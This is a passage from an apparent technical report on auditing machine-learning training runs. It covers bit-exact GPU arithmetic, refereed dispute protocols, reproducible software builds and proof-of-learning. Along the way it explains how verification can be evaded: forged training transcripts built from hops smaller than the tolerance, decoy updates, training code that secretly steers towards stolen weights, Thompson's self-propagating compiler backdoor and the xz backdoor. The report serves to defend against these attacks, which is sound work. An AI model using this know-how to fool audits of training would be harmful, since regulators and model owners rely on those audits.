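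Srivastava and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from random weights for 100 epochs, and fine-tuned the early language model GPT-2 (117 million weights) on Shakespeare. With the logs, every pairing of A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs gave identical weights.

| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
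| Developer's time with logging | 28 s | 11 s |
| Verifier's time following the log | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Size of the compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Roundings the verifier had to correct | about 25 | about 21 |

Storage is the main limitation. The ResNet-50 run has about 78,000 steps, so its logs would fill roughly 7.5 terabytes. Saving the network's weights after every step would take about as much space, since its 23 million 32-bit weights occupy 92 MB. For GPT-2, Srivastava and colleagues calculate that the log takes less than 1/140 of the space that proof-of-learning would need to save the weights at every step. The verifier needs only about 25 of the roughly 456 million log entries that a ResNet-50 step produces, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Rounding more coarsely removed the need for corrections in both tasks with little effect on the models' performance, but it made training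 slower.

The log also gives the developer a little freedom. If n values lie close enough to a rounding boundary, a developer that knows the verifier's GPU could choose which way each one is rounded and pick the model it prefers from 2ⁿ possibilities. All of these models still come from the agreed data and settings, so this would be a poor way to hide training on the patient letters. Srivastava and colleagues leave open what else a developer could achieve by manipulating the log.

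### Fixing the order, or imitating it

A developer can avoid the log by making every chip add numbers in the same order. RepOps, a library from the decentralized machine learning company Gensyn, does this for the common operations in a neural network. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for matrix multiplication. The GPU computes many entries of the result at once, but for each entry it adds the products one at a time, from first to last. This method loses only the speed that the GPU would gain by splitting a single sum among threads.

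They measured the extra time against PyTorch's ordinary kernels, with all computation in FP32 on one GPU.

| Model and task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights, inference | A100 (40 GB) | 58% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, training | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, training | T4 (16 GB) | 374% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights, training | A100 (40 GB) | 312% |
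| Llama, 8 billion weights, LoRA fine-tuning | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |

The overhead of about 60% that Arun and colleagues emphasize therefore applies to one model on one type of GPU. The overhead is smaller for large matrices because they keep the GPU busy even without split sums. The results also depend on FP32, for which most NVIDIA chips follow the IEEE standard. Large models usually train in smaller formats, where support for the standard is less common. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) has since reported identical results across three generations of NVIDIA GPUs with 16-bit weights, but only for one kind of layer and only for inference.

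Hawkeye lets the verifier imitate the developer's GPU on an ordinary processor, without the developer changing anything. This requires knowing exactly how the GPU adds. NVIDIA doesn't fully document the arithmetic of its Tensor Cores, the units that multiply small blocks of matrices, so Badash and colleagues worked it out from carefully chosen inputs. In one test, they chose inputs so that the large products in a sum cancelled each other, then checked whether the small products still contributed to the total. If they did, the chip must have added the large ones together first.

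The tests showed that chips of the A100's generation add the running total and the first eight products in one stage, then the other eight products in a second stage. Chips of the newer H100's generation add all 16 products and the running total at once and keep one more binary digit. Both generations cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. The resulting simulator matched the real chips on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices.

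Hawkeye's simulation is slow, however. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor, and one training step of a large model contains many such multiplications. Badash and colleagues have not yet built the simulator into a complete model, and operations such as attention need further reverse engineering. For now, Hawkeye could help a verifier check a few selected multiplications but could not replay a segment.

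### Exact training on many GPUs

RepOps originally worked on one GPU at a time. With OPEN-1B, Gensyn extended it to a language model of 1.61 billion weights trained on a cluster. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of additions within each GPU and between GPUs, and made the order of the data independent of the cluster. The seed and the dataset define one sequence of text windows. With R groups of GPUs, window number m goes to group m mod R. A larger cluster changes which GPU loads a window but not which windows belong to a step. Random numbers also depend only on the seed and a position in the sequence.

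The design lets an auditor replay any step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and obtain the same bits as the cluster. Gensyn released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Rhyner and colleagues report that training this way takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary BF16 training. They also note that Gensyn claims the method works for any number of devices but reports no replay on a different number.

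Fixing the order is not always enough, because chips from different manufacturers round intermediate results differently in small formats. Rhyner and colleagues therefore try to avoid intermediate rounding altogether. An MXFP4 value is one of a few small numbers multiplied by a power of two. All the products in a sum can therefore be written as whole numbers aₖbₖ times a common unit. The GPU adds them in FP32, which stores whole numbers exactly up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. If

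Σ |aₖ · bₖ| < 2²⁴

then every partial sum fits, whichever products the GPU adds first, and no order can change the result. In their tests on web text, 24 binary digits were enough for 99.2% of the outputs of matrix multiplications. CertiSum checks a slightly stricter condition from statistics that it collects while converting numbers to MXFP4. Where the check fails, it recomputes the output exactly by a slower method, which it also uses from the start for attention and most gradient computations.

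Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got bit-for-bit identical weights and optimizer state. On the AMD chips, changing how the work was split between GPUs didn't change the results either. Compared with inexact training in the same 4-bit format, exact training took 11.8% to 60.5% longer per step for larger inputs and up to 77.3% longer for smaller ones. For the larger inputs, exact training was still faster than training in BF16.

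OPEN-1B shows that a developer can train a complete model of more than a billion weights so that others can check any step exactly. CertiSum extends exact agreement to a larger model and to chips from two manufacturers, but only for 200 steps. Neither result involved a second party repeating a complete training run of this size, and Donaghy and colleagues consider it infeasible to replay all of OPEN-1B on one machine.

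Researchers are still working on individual parts of the problem. For example, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes kernels that add numbers in the same order no matter how many GPUs share a layer.

### Settling a dispute by comparing hashes

Once honest replays agree exactly, a verifier can hash its replayed checkpoint and compare the hash with the developer's. Any difference counts as a failure, so a forger can no longer hide changes within the tolerance. But checking random segments would still usually miss a single altered one, so someone has to repeat the whole run to be certain of finding it.

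The regulator does not have to rerun the training itself. Arun and colleagues base Verde on refereed delegation, a cryptographic method in which two or more parties carry out the same computation and a referee with much less computing power decides between them if their results differ. Suppose the hospital's developer retrains its model in 8,000 steps. At step 5,137 it trains on some of the patient letters, although the transcript lists a minibatch from the retain set. An auditor with its own cluster repeats the run from the transcript and gets a different final hash, so the regulator acts as referee.

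Phase 1 identifies the first training step where the two sides' results differ. Each side has saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps, and sends their hashes to the regulator, who finds the first checkpoint where the hashes disagree. Both sides then re-run the 400 steps before that checkpoint, hashing every 20 steps, and repeat the process at shorter intervals until a single step remains.

| Round | Steps between hashes | Last hash that agrees | First hash that differs | Steps each side re-runs |
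|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 4,800 | 5,200 | none |
| 2 | 20 | 5,120 | 5,140 | 400 |
| 3 | 1 | 5,136 | 5,137 | 20 |

Each side re-runs 420 steps, or 5.25% of the training. With N checkpoints per round, the share is at most

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

which is under 6% for N = 20 and under 1.1% for N = 100. More checkpoints take more storage. For a Llama model with eight billion weights in FP32, Arun and colleagues estimate a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for 100. These figures cover only the weights. Adam's optimizer state is twice as large as the weights, so complete checkpoints would need three times the space. Hashing one complete checkpoint of this model took about 15 seconds.

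**Phase 2 finds the operation.** The two sides now agree on the state before step 5,137 and disagree on the state after it. Each divides the step into its individual operations, such as matrix multiplications and weight updates. For every operation, it records the type, the connections to other operations, and the hashes of the inputs and outputs. The hash that each side gave for this step in phase 1 is the root of a Merkle tree over these records, so neither side can now change its account. The regulator compares the two lists, finds the first record that differs and proceeds according to the difference:

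- If the records name different operations or connections, the regulator consults the agreed definition of the model.
- If the inputs differ, the regulator asks where they came from. For an input from the starting checkpoint or the training data, each side has to prove with a Merkle tree that the input belongs to the committed record. If it came from an earlier operation, the regulator can look it up, because both sides agree on everything before this point.
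- If the inputs agree but the outputs differ, the regulator recomputes that one operation.

A developer that enters the letters as the input will fail the Merkle proof, because the committed minibatch doesn't contain them. If it enters the recorded minibatch, one of the later outputs will be wrong, and the regulator will find it by recomputing the operation. According to Arun and colleagues, this recomputation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee can split the largest multiplications into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. A simulator such as Hawkeye could be useful here, since a 50-second wait for a single multiplication would matter little.

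Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar procedure for their rounding logs. The auditor searches the two sides' Merkle trees for the first difference and can then show it to a judge. A developer that refuses to reveal a requested hash in time fails the audit. For inference, *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a committee re-run a disputed query on the same type of GPU and vote on whether the bytes match.

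### What the referee has to rely on

Verde guarantees the right result only if at least one of the parties that ran the training is honest. If the developer and the auditor submit the same false result, no dispute arises and the referee accepts it. If they submit different false results, the referee exposes one and accepts the other. Arun and colleagues therefore want parties that are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as they might if they rented machines in the same data center. A regulator could itself choose the auditor, perhaps a competitor of the developer. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) observe that protocols with two competing parties often seem to keep their guarantees when both parties act out of self-interest, as long as their goals are opposed.

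The weak referee also depends on someone else to do the heavy computation. With two parties, the total computation is at least twice that of the training, plus the overhead of exact arithmetic. The auditor needs the full training data and a cluster large enough for the run, which could rule out most auditors for the largest models. Donaghy and colleagues would divide the work among many volunteers, each checking a few steps of OPEN-1B. If honest volunteers covered every step, they would find even a single altered one. This works because Gensyn published the dataset, but a hospital could not publish its other patients' records.

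Verde also assumes that everyone agrees on the program before the run, including the starting weights, the training data and the settings. In Gensyn's scenario, the client who orders the training specifies all of this, but in the hospital case the developer would supply most of it. If the developer had left copies of the letters in what it called the retain set, an honest auditor would train on them too, and all the hashes would match.

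## Does the precedent of reproducible software builds carry over to models?

Free software developers have dealt with a similar problem for longer. Anyone can read a free program's source code, but most people install a file that someone else compiled, and they cannot easily tell whether it matches the source. A reproducible build lets others compile the source again and compare hashes. This works well for ordinary programs, but a rebuilder reproduces anything harmful in the inputs, just as an auditor can unknowingly train on the patient letters.

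### Rebuilding a program from its source

A compiler translates source code that people write and read into machine code that a processor runs. *Definitions*, published by the Reproducible Builds project, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the resulting files bit for bit. The build environment includes the versions of the compiler and libraries.

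In *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, Levsen (2026) puts timestamps first among the causes of mismatches, followed by build paths, which are the names of the folders where the build took place. Developers remove such differences by using a fixed date, sorting lists of files and setting random seeds. The project also maintains one tool that strips leftover variation from finished files and another that shows where two files differ.

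Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, records the build environment whenever it compiles a package. A rebuilder uses this record to install the same tools, compiles the source and compares the result with the package Debian distributes. Levsen, who presented Debian's rebuilding service, encourages others to run their own so that users don't have to put all their trust in him. Five or six such services existed for Debian in May 2026. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Debian computer requested signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders before installing a package.

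Each part of this process has a rough counterpart in training.

| Software build | Training run |
|---|---|
| Source code | Training data and training code |
| Build instructions | Settings, seed and order of the minibatches |
| Build environment | Software versions, type and number of chips |
| Compiled program | Final weights |
| Record of the build environment | Part of the training transcript |
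| Independent rebuilder | Auditor who replays the run |

### How many programs rebuild exactly

Success rates differ widely between collections of software. Levsen reports the first figure in the table below, and Reproducible Builds publishes the second, from a separate test that deliberately varies the build conditions. The remaining figures come from studies that the project summarized in its June and July reports (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

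| Software | Test | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, for common PC processors | Rebuilt under the recorded conditions | 97.2% |
| The same release | Rebuilt under varied conditions | 95.4% |
| Nix, a large package collection | Old packages rebuilt, best recent result | 93% |
| F-Droid, a store for Android apps | App versions once confirmed as reproducible | 78% |
| PyPI, the main store for Python packages | Popular releases, rebuilt with two tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |

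Debian reached its rate after 12 years of work, during which contributors fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs. In May 2026, its release team started blocking new packages that rebuilders cannot reproduce, and existing packages that stop being reproducible, from its next release, though it still allows exceptions (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Levsen calls reaching 100% "a political decision and nothing technical".

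The F-Droid result matters for audits long after training. The researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had once passed the test. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those were identical, which gives the 78% in the table. Missing dependencies (other software the app needs) caused 76% of the failed builds. An auditor who replays a training run years later could have the same problem, so the developer should archive the software as well as the list of version numbers.

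The PyPI researchers also looked for packages that were equivalent but not identical. Their tool uses fixed rules to remove differences that do not matter, then compares what is left. Among rebuilds from equivalent source, it matched 60.2% of one rebuilding tool's packages and 78.9% of the other's. The tolerance in proof-of-learning is cruder because it allows any small difference, whatever the cause.

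### A change that the source does not contain

Rebuilders who all use the same malicious compiler will agree with one another. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explains how to make such a compiler. He changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that let him log in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. After compiling and installing this version, he could delete both changes from the source, and the installed compiler would still insert them whenever it compiled the clean source.

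David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect such a compiler by bringing in a second one, building on an idea from Henry Spencer. Let s be the compiler's source code, A the compiled version under suspicion, and T a compiler from someone else. In the simplest case, where the developer used A's own earlier copy to compile it, the check takes two steps:

X = T(s)

Y = X(s)

First, T compiles s into a compiler, X. The machine code of X will usually differ from that of A, because T translates differently. But if A is an unaltered build of s, X and A both do what s specifies, so they produce the same output from the same input. When X compiles s, the result, Y, should therefore equal A bit for bit. If A contains a change that is missing from s, Y will lack it and the comparison will fail.

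Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* formally proves that the method works and demonstrates it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that he deliberately corrupted. The compiler under test must be deterministic. The second compiler need not be, and it could even be malicious as long as nothing hidden in it affects the check. To evade detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the person checking can choose the second one after the attack.

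On his web page about the method, Wheeler describes how developers used it to check GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source. They compiled it on three Linux-based systems with three versions of GCC and got identical results. Wheeler cautions that this adds only limited confidence, because the versions of GCC are closely related.

An auditor could apply the same idea to training software. Suppose the developer's compiled training library contains hidden code that mixes the patient letters into some of the gradients. The weights will match if the auditor replays the run with that same file, but they will differ in the affected segments if the auditor compiles the library's source with a compiler of its own choosing and replays with the result. This test works only if libraries built with different honest compilers produce identical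 weights. Software with a fixed order of additions, such as Gensyn's for OPEN-1B, comes close to guaranteeing this. Replaying a step on another manufacturer's chip could also expose some changes hidden in hardware.

The old model's weights are another hidden input to approximate unlearning. Repeating the unlearning phase exactly would carry forward any influence of the letters that remains in those weights, much as Thompson's compiler carried its changes into the next one. GNU Mes developers try to shrink the unreadable file from which everything else is built. The equivalent for a model is the chain of transcripts back to random weights that proof-of-learning requires.

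### Signed records of how a file was made

Signed provenance records let users check where a program came from without rebuilding it. A build service signs a statement that identifies the source, the build process and the hash of the result. in-toto provides a common format for these statements. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines security levels for build services and the records they produce. Checking a signature and a hash takes almost no computation, but the user has to trust the service that signed the statement.

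Two papers in the June report disagree on how much rebuilding adds. The developers of DevGuard, a software security project, build their program on two independent platforms and compare the hashes. They argue that matching hashes are stronger evidence against tampering during the build than a provenance record alone. Muto and Suzaki, of the Institute of Information Security in Yokohama, point out that a rebuild cannot show whether the original build used the intended tools and inputs, and may reproduce a compromised one. Their system records which files the build process opened, so that others can check the build without repeating it. An auditor might want both kinds of evidence, since they test different things.

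Something similar is possible for weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes C2PA, a standard that some cameras and image generators already use. A C2PA record is a signed list of statements about who made a file, how they made it and which other files they used. A hash ties the record to the file. The standard also covers files other than images and video, so a developer could presumably give a weights file a record that names the training datasets.

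The signature would not guarantee that the list is complete. Balan and colleagues note that C2PA requires trust in the software that signs an edited photo, since an attacker who takes over that software can forge signatures for any image. The hospital's developer controls its training software, so it could leave the letters off the list and still produce a valid signature. The signed list would be little better than the signed statement the regulator already has, unless someone else, or hardware the developer cannot control, did the signing.

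### When the declared inputs are harmful

In March 2024, Andres Freund noticed that logins on some of his Debian systems were using an unusual amount of processing power. He traced this to xz, a widely used set of tools for compressing files. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that someone had planted a backdoor in the files that the xz project itself published.

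The attacker had hidden part of the backdoor in the public repository, where developers keep and review the source code, in compressed files that looked like test data. The line that activated it appeared only in the packaged release files, which Linux distributors download and compile. During the build, this line ran a script that extracted code from those compressed files and, under certain conditions, altered the instructions for compiling the library.

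Anyone who rebuilt from the release files under the same conditions would have produced the same backdoored library, with matching hashes. Comparing the release files with the repository would have revealed the extra line. Sourceware's *Security warning about xz library compromise*, a message to developers of compilers and related tools, blames the attack partly on release files that nobody could regenerate from the repository. It also blames social engineering, which it says has no easy technical fix.

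A training dataset goes through a comparable packaging step. Developers collect raw text, filter it, remove duplicates and convert it into numbers. Balan and colleagues list this as a separate stage of the AI pipeline and find that current pipelines do not make it fully verifiable. If the hospital's developer added the letters at this stage, a replay that began with the packaged dataset would match perfectly. The auditor would also have to repeat the packaging from the raw files.

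The test files in the xz repository are a harder problem, because reviewers did not recognize what they contained even though the files were openly available. Most of the input to a training run is data too. A hash search would find exact copies of the letters in the retain set, but it would miss compressed, translated or reworded versions.

### Where models differ from programs

The most obvious difference is how much computing power a rebuild takes. A few volunteer services can keep rebuilding Debian because compiling a typical package takes little. Rebuilding a model means training it again, so two independent confirmations would take two more training runs. Even OPEN-1B, which comes closest to reproducible software builds among the models discussed so far, is too large for a volunteer with one machine to retrain. Auditors can check part of the work using its published checkpoints, but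 only a full rebuild confirms the whole result.

Secret data weaken the method further. Debian can invite anyone to rebuild its packages because the source is public, and OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* describes a verified build as one on which several outside parties can agree. The hospital cannot make its retain set public, and AI companies often want to keep their data and models private. In a framework from Sungshin Women's University, also described in the June report, a trusted authority rebuilds a software inventory and records its hash, and users compare their copy with that hash. As a similar compromise, a regulator's auditor could retrain the hospital model in confidence and publish the hash of the weights.

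The hospital could then check the model it received, but it would depend on a single auditor, whose mistakes nobody else could easily find. People who use the model only through an online service could not hash the weights. Balan and colleagues point out that these users cannot verify which version of a model is answering them.

The most important difference is what a reviewer can learn from the inputs. Levsen stresses that insecure software remains insecure when it builds reproducibly. For Wheeler, the benefit of a successful check is that developers can review source code, which they are used to reading, instead of machine code. Notes from a 2025 meeting, Reproducible Builds' *Collaborative Working Sessions*, include "human verifiable inputs" among the ideas for a new definition. An auditor can likewise review training code and read any document in the dataset, but cannot reliably predict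 from them what the trained weights will do.

This limits some claims about unlearning more than others. A regulator that only wants to know whether the developer retrained without the letters does not need to predict the model's behavior. An exact rebuild from random weights would tie the model to a particular dataset, which the auditor could then search for the letters. But to find out whether the model can still reveal a patient's diagnosis, the regulator will have to test the model itself.

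## Why did early checks accept forged transcripts, and what repairs them?

A full, exact rebuild checks every segment and needs no tolerance for mismatches, but few verifiers would have enough computing power to do one for a large model. Proof-of-learning saves computation by replaying only some segments, and it accepts small mismatches. Jia and colleagues published the scheme in March 2021. By August, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported forged transcripts that exploited the partial replay and the tolerance to pass the check, and that took less time to make than honest training.

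In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that includes all seven people who proposed proof-of-learning, consider a forger who has stolen the finished weights but not the record of the run. They trace the scheme's security to three assumptions: one tolerance can separate hardware noise from fraud at every step, the updates selected for checking represent the whole run, and nobody can find a valid path to known weights with less computation than training takes. Their experiments broke the first two. Nobody has proved or refuted the third.

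### One tolerance for every step

Jia and colleagues assumed that hardware noise behaves the same way at every step, so they used a single tolerance for the whole run. One way they suggested to choose it was to take the average size of a few gradient updates. But the tolerance limits only the distance between two end points. Let g be the recorded update, meaning the recorded end of a segment minus its start, and let g′ be the update that the verifier obtains by replay. Writing ‖g‖ for the length of g,

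‖g − g′‖ ≤ ‖g‖ + ‖g′‖

If the tolerance is 0.05 and neither update is longer than 0.02, the mismatch cannot exceed 0.04. The segment passes whatever it contains.

Both groups used this gap to forge transcripts that went from random starting weights to the stolen model in many moves, each smaller than the tolerance, under conditions in which real training would barely change the weights. Zhang and colleagues created these conditions by slightly altering the training images, which takes a good deal of computation. Fang and colleagues needed almost no computation because they created them through the recorded settings.

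Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on the same image classifiers that Jia and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10, the faster version of the attack succeeded with forged transcripts of 1,000 to 6,000 steps, while honest training took 78,000. These transcripts had smaller reproduction errors than honest ones, and people could not see the changes to the images. The attack also worked when the forger and the real owner used different halves of the dataset.

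Fang and colleagues accept the conclusion but dispute much of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues had first tried to alter one minibatch so that a single training step would produce the stolen weights. In their own test on CIFAR-10, this method gave an error of 0.28, compared with 0.03 for an honest record. Fang and colleagues could not make it work either. They point out that a CIFAR-10 image contains only 3,072 numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 contains about 270,000. This difference cannot fully explain the failure, because a forger can alter all 128 images in a minibatch, which together contain about 393,000 numbers.

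The method with many short hops worked only when the segments were long and the tolerance was loose. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues used 100 steps per segment and a tolerance of a tenth of the reference distance (the distance between two independently trained models). When Fang and colleagues used 10 steps and a hundredth of the reference distance, the search for suitable images failed. They argue that the verifier should set the checkpoint interval, so that a forger could not rely on long segments.

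The two groups' measurements also disagreed. In the blog post *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues noted that the honest reproduction errors reported by Zhang and colleagues were about ten times smaller than those in the original work. They could get such small errors only by creating and checking the record on the same machine. They suspected that Zhang and colleagues had done this, but had no code from that group to check at the time. They recommended publishing hashes of the training data instead of the data itself, so that a thief would have no images to alter. This remedy does not stop the attack in their later paper, which works with random data.

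In that later test, the verifier replayed every update, with a tolerance of 0.008 of the reference distance. The forged transcripts still passed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with errors far below the tolerance. The forger needed at most the computation of one forward pass per segment, whereas honest training needs about three times that per step. Replaying more segments therefore does not help. Lowering the tolerance does not help much either, because the forger can shorten its hops to keep passing, while honest records begin to fail.

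Fang and colleagues prove that each step has a smallest tolerance that accepts a chosen share of honest replays, such as 99.9%, and a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen limit. If the largest is below the smallest, no tolerance meets both goals. The proof does not show how to find either value, since the noise depends on the hardware and software. Zhang and colleagues observed that honest errors shrink late in training and considered a stricter tolerance there, but concluded that a forger could respond by placing its later checkpoints closer together.

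### A tolerance that scales with the update

The repair that Fang and colleagues propose is to compare the mismatch with the distance the weights moved. The verifier accepts a segment only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where α is a number the verifier chooses. The invented example below uses a model with two weights, a fixed tolerance of 0.05 and α = 1.

| | Early honest segment | Late honest segment | Forged segment |
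|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded update g | (0.400, 0.300) | (0.0040, 0.0030) | (0.0120, 0.0160) |
| Replayed update g′ | (0.410, 0.290) | (0.0041, 0.0029) | (0.0003, −0.0004) |
| Length of g | 0.500 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |
| Length of g′ | 0.502 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
| Mismatch | 0.014 | 0.00014 | 0.020 |
| Result with the fixed tolerance | accept | accept | accept |
| Relative tolerance | 0.500 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
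| Result with the relative tolerance | accept | accept | reject |

The forged mismatch is about 40 times its relative tolerance. A fixed tolerance of 0.01 would also reject the forged segment, but it would reject the early honest one too, and the forger could get under it with shorter hops. Shorter hops do not get under the relative tolerance, because it shrinks with them.

The rule also limits the angle between the two updates. The vectors g, g′ and g − g′ form a triangle. With α = 1, the mismatch must be the triangle's shortest side, so the angle is less than 60 degrees. With α = 0.1, it is less than 6 degrees. Fang and colleagues argue that noise in honest training should rarely change the direction much, since training succeeds despite the noise.

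In their tests, α = 1 was enough to reject both their own forgeries and those made with the method of Zhang and colleagues. Honest models trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs, so the rule did not reject updates just for being small. But they do not claim the rule is optimal, and they leave open whether a forger could get around it. An angle of almost 60 degrees leaves a forger plenty of room, and to use a smaller α, a verifier first has to measure the noise in honest runs. SciCheck also scales its error to the size of the update, and its loosest tolerances still let a partly invented segment through. If the run is bitwise reproducible, the verifier can avoid the problem by allowing no mismatch.

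### A selection that the forger could predict

To save computation, a verifier needs a small set of updates that it can check instead of the whole run. Fang and colleagues call a set representative if it contains at least one invalid update whenever the run does, so checking it would be as good as checking every update. The largest updates in each epoch are not a representative set, because a forger can choose which updates will be largest.

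Jia and colleagues had warned that a forger could use genuine but oversized updates as decoys. Fang and colleagues used this attack against a verifier that replayed the five largest updates per epoch. They computed five large updates honestly in each epoch and invented the rest. To detect the forgery, a verifier had to replay more than five updates per epoch. If each update covers a single step, the forger has to compute only 5 of the 390 steps in an epoch, or about 1.3%.

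Random draws made after the developer has committed to the transcript work well against this forgery. One draw has only a 1.3% chance of landing on a genuine step, and two draws have about a 0.02% chance of both landing on genuine steps. However, the draws help only if a false step fails the tolerance check when the verifier replays it. With the fixed tolerance, even a verifier that replayed every update accepted the forgeries made of tiny hops.

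Random draws would still usually miss the single jump in a splice, so a verifier may want to check some of the largest updates too. Even then, it could miss a few small false updates in an otherwise honest run. Fang and colleagues consider finding a representative set of updates an open problem. They expect a solution would have to account for how updates depend on one another, whereas the original rule measures each update separately.

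The verifier must keep secret which updates it draws, but not the rule for selecting them. Fang and colleagues criticize Zhang and colleagues for assuming that the forger knows the tolerance, but their own threat model also assumes that the forger knows it, along with the number of updates to be checked and the selection rule. A regulator is safer assuming that the forger has this knowledge, because Jia and colleagues suggest that a law could set the tolerance and the number of updates to check, and a forger could read the law.

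### A cheaper path to known weights

The forgeries described so far contain false steps, so a better check can find them. But if a thief found minibatches and settings that really do lead from random weights to the stolen model, every replay would succeed, whatever the tolerance and whichever steps the verifier selected. The transcript's only flaw would be that it took less work to produce than the owner's training. Jia and colleagues had not proved that such a forgery is impossible.

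Fang and colleagues looked for such paths. Independently trained ResNet-20 models end up about 71 apart, which is more than the length of their weight vectors (about 55). A thief is therefore very unlikely to reach the stolen weights by chance and would have to steer towards them.

A forger could try to steer training toward the stolen model by choosing the order of the training examples. Fang and colleagues computed the update that each example would cause on its own, both for a new model and for one trained for 200 epochs. Every update moved the weights further from the stolen model. A minibatch's update is the average of its examples' updates, so reordering the data is unlikely to help.

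They also tried to create artificial training data that would lead to the stolen weights, but moving the model closer to those weights tended to conflict with lowering the training loss. Finally, they let the forger manipulate the optimizer, which the original threat model does not allow. The distance to the stolen weights then fell steadily, but it was still far from zero after as much computation as honest training uses.

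These experiments rule out only particular methods. A neural network's loss has many minima, points where no small change to the weights lowers it. Researchers have not established whether knowing one minimum makes it easier to construct a valid training path that ends there. Fang and colleagues show that a procedure that takes much less computation than honest training would tend to produce transcripts of a kind that honest training rarely produces. A verifier could perhaps look for such transcripts, but Fang and colleagues have not developed a test for them.

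If a model's owner publishes a timestamped hash of its transcript before anyone steals the model, it can show in an ownership dispute that its record came first, however little compute the thief used to make a second one. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) proposes building the developer's identity into the random seed to deal with stolen models. It also assumes that attackers are rational and cheat only when they gain from it.

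Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing replay with a cryptographic proof of the whole training run, but they expect the overhead to be overwhelming. Reuel and colleagues still list proof-of-learning that withstands forgery attacks as an open problem in AI governance.

### What the checkpoints reveal about the data

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes a more recent approach, based on what a thief with limited computation can do. It assumes that a thief cannot train with less computation than the owner unless the thief's training program steers towards the stolen model. It also assumes that finding data that produce a chosen update takes more computation than computing an update from given data, unless the program produces the same update for any data.

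It follows that a cheap forgery has one of two weaknesses. Either its training program partly ignores the data, or the data do not resemble the real training data. For forgeries with a manipulated program, Chang and colleagues prove that

I(D; T) > I(D′; T′)

D is the honest training data and T is the resulting sequence of checkpoints, while D′ and T′ are the forger's versions. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Each update in an honest run depends heavily on the minibatch, but in the forged run the weights approach the stolen model whichever examples are used, so the checkpoints contain less information about the data.

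The checkpoints contain far too many numbers for a verifier to measure this directly. Instead, without needing to see the training data, the verifier takes a stretch of the recorded run and searches for a small set of artificial images that would take the submitted training program from the first checkpoint in that stretch to the last. It then trains new models on those images and tests them on real ones. If the new models do well, the checkpoints must have contained useful information about real data. When several parties claim the same model, the verifier picks the party whose record gives the highest accuracy.

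Chang and colleagues tested this on three networks, with seven forged records made by four methods. The table shows the accuracy obtained from the honest record divided by the accuracy obtained from the most successful forgery. The verifier picks the right party when this ratio is above 1.

| Dataset and number of artificial images | Small convolutional network | ResNet18 | ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|---|
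| CIFAR-10, 10 images | 0.60 | 0.81 | no result |
| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images | 1.19 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 images | 0.94 | 1.07 | no result |
| CIFAR-100, 500 images | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100, 1,000 images | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.41 |

The verifier always chose the honest record with the largest sets of images, though a ratio of 1.07 is a narrow margin for a court. With too few images, it often chose a forgery. Chang and colleagues report the ratio for ResNet18 with 1,000 images as both 1.30 and 1.16, so the exact margin there is uncertain.

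The test still did better than an earlier method that judges a training record by six statistics. When Chang and colleagues tried that method on an honest record and a forged one, five of the statistics were identical for both, and the sixth made the forged record look more genuine.

In most settings, the hardest forgery to detect used a training program that secretly steered the model towards the stolen weights. Chang and colleagues assume that the verifier receives only an executable, because reimplementing every submitted program would be too much work. An auditor who can read and compile the source code might find the hidden steering directly. Chang and colleagues have not tested the method on large language models. The search would take much more computation there, and most existing search techniques were designed for images and may not carry over.

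### When the forger is the model's own developer

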